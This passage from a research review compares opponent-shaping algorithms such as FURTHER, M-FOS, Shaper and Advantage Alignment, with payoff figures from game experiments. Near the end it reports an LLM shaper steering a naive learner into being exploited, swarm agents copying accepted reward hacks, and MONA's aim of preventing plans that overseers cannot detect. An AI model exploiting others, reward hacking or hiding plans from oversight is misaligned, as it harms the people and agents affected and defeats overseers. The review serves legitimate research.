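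With LILI's discount factor of 0.99, an agent does better by holding out whenever the wait is at most 68 steps. In the simple case, the wait would be longer only if the initial estimate for S were more than about 33 times the estimate for B, which could happen, for example, if the estimate for B starts near zero. But the Q-learner also explores at a rate of 5%, and its estimate for B tends to rise every time it tries B against B. So a well-trained agent with γ = 0.99 should probably hold out too.

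Holding out is hard to learn because it lowers agent 1's reward until agent 1 plays B often enough to change the Q-learner's preference. If agent 1 still mixes its actions and plays B with probability b, the Q-learner averages b per step from B and 2(1 − b) from S, so it comes to prefer B only if b is above 2/3. This difficulty applies to both FURTHER and LILI, but a method with more accurate value estimates is more likely to overcome it.

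Here the two targets differ in a second way, which has little to do with patience. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use a classic result to split the discounted value of a state into three parts:

discounted value = ρ/(1 − γ) + differential value + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

The first part is the same in every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose, but the critic still has to learn it. With an average reward of 2, it is 200 at γ = 0.99 and 2,000 at γ = 0.999. A 1% error in an estimate of 200 is as large as the reward the agent loses by waiting one more step in Bach or Stravinsky. FURTHER's target removes this constant by subtracting ρ₁, but LILI's target doesn't.

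Naik and colleagues tested the effect with ordinary Q-learning on a task in which the agent decides which jobs to admit to a set of servers. At γ = 0.99, the learned values were around 268 without the subtraction and 0.42 with it. As γ approached 1, performance got worse only without the subtraction.

Larger tests gave similar but less consistent results. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on 15 simulated robot tasks. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that both FURTHER and LILI build on, earned less reward on 13 of them, though some declines were tiny. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm they tested, but some of the decline at large γ remained. These tasks each had a single agent, so the results aren't direct evidence of what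 happened to LILI.

Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They report that LILI fell short of the best outcome at every discount factor they tried, and that its learning became unstable, with large errors in the critic, as γ approached 1. If heavy discounting were the whole problem, raising γ toward 1 should have solved it. More likely, LILI discounts future rewards too heavily when γ is low and is too unstable when γ is high. FURTHER avoids both problems, which is a practical advantage, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes to the gain. Testing a version of LILI with the target r₁ − ρ₁ + γv₁(s′, z₂′) would help separate them. If it matched FURTHER at γ = 0.99, the gain would come from subtracting ρ₁ rather than from the infinite horizon.

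### The coordination game: the only shared gain

In the second test, two copies of the same algorithm played a game in which each agent earned 4 if both played U, 8 if both played D, and nothing if they chose differently. FURTHER pairs consistently reached D within 5,000 steps. LILI and MASAC pairs sometimes got stuck at U, though LILI did better than MASAC. This was the only one of the five tests in which FURTHER raised every agent's reward.

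It is also an easy test of cooperation. Neither agent can gain by betraying the other, and D is both the safer choice and the better one. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to play either action, D yields 4 on average and U only 2. D has the higher expected payoff whenever the other agent plays it more than a third of the time. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma would be harder tests, but Kim and colleagues did not report self-play in those games or in Bach or Stravinsky, where two patient agents could end in deadlock.

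### Three contests

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Kim and colleagues added up the difference between the two agents' rewards over a million steps. FURTHER came out ahead of both LILI and MASAC, with a bigger lead over MASAC, but both leads were small for a run that long. Winning every round would give a lead of 2 million, and their chart's scale ends not far above 60,000, so FURTHER won at most about 52% of the rounds.

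Whatever FURTHER gains in this game, its opponent loses. FURTHER can gain only if the opponent has not reached the equilibrium of choosing at random with equal probabilities, because nobody can earn more than 0 on average against a player who does that. Learners in games of this kind often cycle through strategies, as in the example of the two players who spiral away from xy = 0. The assumption that k = 1 is therefore least plausible in this test, and FURTHER may lead because it exploits opponents while they are still changing, not because it steers them toward a final policy.

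RoboSumo is a wrestling match between two simulated four-legged robots, each trying to push the other out of a ring. Each robot controls its joints with eight continuous numbers. It receives 128 numbers describing its own body and part of its opponent's, but not the opponent's limb positions or velocities. It earns a reward of 5 for winning and smaller rewards for approaching and pushing the opponent. Averaged over all of training, FURTHER won 60.6% of matches against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC.

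These are the clearest numbers in the evaluation, but they don't show that FURTHER won by influencing how its opponents learned. A robot can also win because it moves better. Wan and colleagues' tasks included similar four-legged robots that had to run forward, and every algorithm they tested earned more on these tasks when it subtracted the average reward. The same effect may explain part of FURTHER's advantage over LILI. One could test this by freezing both policies after training and letting them compete without learning, since an advantage that came purely from better movement would persist.

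In the last test, two teams of 25 agents move around a grid and attack each other. Modeling 49 other learners separately would take a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues used a mean-field version of FURTHER, in which each agent predicts only the average action of its neighbors and keeps a single latent strategy for them. All 50 agents learned separately, without sharing parameters. The FURTHER team outperformed a team that used the mean-field version of LILI, and MIT News reports that it won more often.

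The result shows that the method runs with many agents. It is weaker evidence of shaping, because an agent that sees only an average can't tell which neighbor is learning what, and it has little influence on any average. The teams compete, since one wins by eliminating the other, but their rewards don't sum to zero as they do in matching pennies. An agent earns 5 for killing an opponent and 0.2 for an attack, and loses 0.1 when it dies.

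### The missing comparisons

In the three games with payoff tables, Kim and colleagues also tested two other methods. DRON infers the other agents' current strategies but does not predict how they will change, and MOA gives an agent extra reward for influencing others' actions. Both generally did worse than FURTHER, and DRON was particularly easy to exploit in matching pennies.

Of the methods that account for other agents' learning, Kim and colleagues ran only LILI and MOA. They did not run LOLA, its successors, or M-FOS, a method that learns to shape an opponent over many repeated games. They write of the whole group, LOLA included, that "we observe that these methods can converge to a less desirable solution". The claim that FURTHER outperforms earlier shaping methods therefore rests mainly on a comparison with a modified version of either LILI or MOA.

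Kim and colleagues also did not train FURTHER on the prisoner's dilemma. They only calculated the best reward that an agent could reach in it against a Q-learner, so the experiments don't show whether a FURTHER agent would teach a naive learner to cooperate on equal terms or extort it.

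## What other shaping experiments show about cooperation and exploitation

Researchers have tested several other shaping methods against naive learners, including in the prisoner's dilemma. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, and *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Advantage Alignment. The table compares both with LOLA and FURTHER.

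| Method | How far ahead it looks | What it must know about the other agent | Second derivatives? | What it maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | One learning step | Payoffs, learning rule, and parameters (or a model fitted to its actions) | Yes | Own discounted return after that step |
| M-FOS | A fixed number of learning updates (16 or 100 in the experiments) | Policy parameters in small games, past play in larger ones | No | Own reward added up over those updates |
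| FURTHER | No limit | Actions | No | Own average reward per step |
| Advantage Alignment | As far as the discount factor reaches, without simulating any updates | Actions and rewards | No | Own discounted return, counting the other agent's response |

### M-FOS: each episode is one move

M-FOS treats each episode of a game as a single move in a larger game. Before each episode, the M-FOS agent chooses its policy based on the policies both agents used in the previous one. Its reward for this move is its total reward from the episode. The other agent then updates its policy in its usual way, and the M-FOS agent moves again. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger game lasts for 100 of these updates.

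Lu and colleagues train the rule for picking policies with either PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, or a genetic algorithm, which tries random variations of a network and keeps the best. Neither method needs a derivative of the other agent's learning step, but both need the other agent to start over from a fresh policy thousands of times. A FURTHER agent learns during one continuing interaction, which is closer to situations where the opponent can't be reset.

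In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS, a shaper that looked 100 updates ahead, earned −0.51 per step against a naive learner, which earned −2.14. In the same tournament, a naive learner earned −1.98 against another naive learner and −1.52 against LOLA. So compared with playing another naive learner, it again did better against LOLA but did worse against M-FOS.

The M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated often enough. It then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection, and the naive learner, which changes its policy only a little at a time, kept responding to M-FOS's previous policy. Because it adapted slowly, the naive learner earned −2.14, less than the −2 that a player can guarantee by always defecting. Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and plays close to the best response. Adapting this quickly should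 keep the opponent from earning much less than −2, but M-FOS still extorted it for an unequal share, earning −0.71 itself.

The training algorithm mattered as much as the objective. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm, and put the better result for M-FOS in their main table. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm found a strategy that earned −0.73 and left LOLA with −2.09, while the PPO version ended near mutual cooperation, at −1.03 and −1.02. Against the naive learner, PPO found the harsher strategy. The genetic version left the naive learner with −1.69, better than it would have done against another naive learner. An M-FOS agent that cooperates may therefore just have failed to find a way to exploit its opponent.

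Two M-FOS agents earned −1.01 each with policies close to tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also describes how M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners but reaches reciprocity when it trains against itself. Agents that learn side by side are unstable and depend heavily on their starting policies, so to reach reciprocity, Lu and colleagues first paired each M-FOS agent only with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

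Two shapers can also do each other great harm. In the game of chicken, each player gains 1 by driving straight at an opponent who swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. Each LOLA agent learned to drive straight because it predicted that its opponent would learn to swerve, and pairs of them averaged −85.96. M-FOS pairs avoided this and averaged −0.01. Two patient FURTHER agents could get stuck in a similar way to the LOLA pairs.

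In the Coin Game, M-FOS earned 44.26 against a PPO agent, which earned −24.62. Two PPO agents playing each other earned 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents earned 20.56 each. The PPO agent facing M-FOS did learn to pick up more coins of its own color, but its large loss means that the M-FOS agent did not do the same. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) nevertheless describes M-FOS in this experiment as guiding its partner "toward socially optimal cooperation".

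### Shaper: one network instead of two

In the Coin Game, M-FOS uses two networks. One reads the record of the last episode and passes a short vector to the other, which plays the next episode. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) merged the two networks into one in a method called Shaper, described in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They argue that a shaping agent has to remember the current episode to reward or punish the other agent's recent moves, and earlier episodes to notice what that agent is learning. Shaper's network keeps its internal memory when an episode ends and clears it only after a whole series of episodes.

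Khan and colleagues' results also differ sharply between games. In the Coin Game, the Shaper agent earned 4.63 per episode and its naive partner −3.35. In a grid-world prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating takes a series of moves, the two earned 22.44 and 21.49, roughly three to four times as much as naive learners earned there without a shaper. M-FOS showed almost the opposite pattern when Khan and colleagues trained it with evolution strategies, a relative of the genetic algorithm. Both agents gained in the Coin Game (3.13 for M-FOS and 2.27 for its partner), but in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma M-FOS earned 15.49 and its partner 23.88.

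Khan and colleagues consider the Coin Game a poor test because simple strategies can shape an opponent in it. A method with no memory of earlier episodes earned the highest reward in the game, 5.44, and reduced its opponent's reward the most.

### Advantage Alignment: reciprocity in the learning rule

M-FOS has to discover reciprocity by trial and error, whereas Advantage Alignment builds it into the learning rule. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the agent would expect on average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Duque and colleagues replace agent 1's advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

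A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, β sets the strength of the shaping, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far. If it has gone well, the new term favors actions that benefit agent 2. If it has gone badly, the term favors actions that hurt agent 2.

Suppose cooperating hurts agent 1 a little (A₁ = −0.5) and helps agent 2 (A₂ = 1), with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the sum is 2, the modified advantage is −0.5 + 1.8 = 1.3, and agent 1 learns to cooperate more. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −2.3, and agent 1 learns to cooperate less.

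The formula assumes that the more reward the other agent expects from an action, the more likely it is to choose that action. Agent 1 can change these expectations by changing its own policy. LOQA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, makes the same assumption but differentiates through an estimate of the other agent's policy. Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term matches theirs except for a scaling factor, and that under some restrictive conditions LOLA's also reduces to products of the two agents' advantages.

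The term that Advantage Alignment adds is provably zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it won't disturb agents that have reached a good one. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium. Advantage Alignment can steer learners away from it beforehand, but the added term won't move two agents that have already settled there.

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted an agent that always defected. They also cooperated with an agent that always cooperated, although they could have earned more by taking its coins. This cooperation comes from the learning rule, since a shaper that maximized only its own reward would have exploited that agent.

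Duque and colleagues also tested a larger game, in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples are nearby. Five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that overharvested. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit the others scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 and the next best method scored 0.94. Duque and colleagues used the best of 10 training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

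### What recent work builds on

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk. Agents trained this way ended up with more total wealth than ordinary PPO agents while spending less on mitigation. For this comparison, the researchers made mitigation 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, where the companies' private interests had hardly conflicted with the common interest.

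*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces D-BOS, a method for games with hidden roles that shapes what other agents believe instead of what they learn. The agent predicts how its actions will change the others' beliefs about its role over the next few steps, and chooses actions that lead to beliefs in its favor. In Avalon, a game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, the best version of D-BOS won 55.7% of games, compared with 34.3% for PPO.

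Looking further ahead didn't always help. In a visually more complex game, D-BOS won 20.5% of games when looking three steps ahead and 6.6% when looking five steps ahead, while PPO won 10.1%. The three-step result varied a lot between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. Sane and colleagues expected a decline because they had proved that their bound on the error in the shaping signal grows faster than the number of steps.

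None of these later methods uses FURTHER's infinite-horizon objective. Shaper adds up rewards over a fixed series of episodes, while Advantage Alignment and D-BOS discount future rewards. D-BOS's trouble with longer horizons may not apply to FURTHER, which learns long-run values from experience instead of simulating a chain of updates.

### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models. The experiments used gemma-2-2b-it, which is small by current standards at about 2 billion parameters. In each round, the model reads the rules and the last pair of moves and answers with a single token, such as C or D. A naive learner updates with PPO after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updates only after every five episodes, so its opponent updates five times before the shaper updates once. The shaper also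 receives a running count of how often each pair of moves has occurred, which carries over between episodes.

The shaper maximizes its total reward over these 100 rounds. Like a FURTHER agent, it weights every round equally, but it ignores anything after the 100th. The table shows the average reward per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
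| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaping results are averages over five random seeds. Three of the baselines (chicken, stag hunt and the game with the bonus) used ten.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. To average 3.96, the shaper must have defected against a cooperating opponent in at least 96% of rounds. During training, it first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. The result was similar whether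 the opponent began by cooperating about 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

The opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting, so it had learned to act against its own interest. This may not last, because if the opponent kept learning and occasionally tried defecting, it should eventually discover that defecting earns more. FURTHER's objective concerns this eventual outcome, which a few hundred rounds of training can't show.

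The conditions also favored the shaper. The researchers adjusted its training settings for each game and opponent, but gave the naive learners mostly the same settings throughout. In matching pennies, they cut the naive learners' learning rate by a factor of ten because the learners otherwise settled on predictable moves.

The researchers gave a naive learner a similar count of past moves. The learner still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. But because the learner's count restarted with every episode, the test can't separate the effect of a longer memory from that of training on five episodes at once.

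The stag hunt had the opposite result. Without a shaper, nine in ten runs ended with both players hunting hare, for a payoff of 1 each. With a shaper, all runs ended with both hunting stag, for about 4 each. This required no change to the payoffs because the best outcome for the shaper was also the best for its opponent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players cooperated only after the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this led to an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected.

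### When shaping helps and when it harms

A self-interested shaper tries to lead the other agent to the outcome that gives the shaper the highest reward. In the stag hunt, this helps both agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best by defecting while the other agent cooperates, and it can steer a slow learner into that outcome. Cooperation is more likely when the other agent can retaliate, as when two M-FOS agents play each other, or when the learning rule favors reciprocity.

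Kim and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that, although FURTHER can improve social outcomes in cooperative and self-play settings, some applications may do harm by "taking advantage of other agents' defective decision-making". This makes it sound as if the agents' decision-making was defective before any shaping. In the ShapeLLM experiment, the shaper made the opponent's decisions defective, since the same learner earned 1.00 without a shaper.

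The main argument for shaping is that the alternative, often mutual defection, can be worse. Khan and colleagues point out that in pollution and arms races, for example, agents may be better off cooperating even if others gain more than they do. LOLA's effect on a naive learner and the stag hunt results support this. But the naive learners that played against the PPO version of M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma, and against ShapeLLM, would have been better off with mutual defection. Total reward is misleading here because, in the ShapeLLM experiment, the two players' combined reward rose from 2.00 to 4.06 while the opponent's own reward fell by nine-tenths.

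How much shaping matters for deployed AI agents depends partly on whether they keep training on their interactions with others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* suggests that it could matter for models that do. However, the paper tested only one small model in two-player games with two actions and no conversation, so it provides little evidence about agents that can negotiate or make threats.

Agents can also influence each other without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. These agents influenced each other by example rather than by shaping how each other's policies change in training.

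Kim and colleagues treat a short horizon as a defect, but some safety researchers shorten an agent's horizon on purpose. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximize only each step's immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of whether the step is a good idea in the long run. They intend this to prevent the agent from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways the overseer would not want but can't detect.

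Exploiting another learner can be a plan of this kind. M-FOS's opening moves against a naive learner look like ordinary tit-for-tat, and their purpose becomes clear only from its later moves. An agent trained with MONA would have no incentive to set up such a strategy unless the overseer approved of the individual steps. It would also have no incentive to accept losses now to teach a partner to cooperate, unless the overseer recognized the value of doing so and rewarded it.
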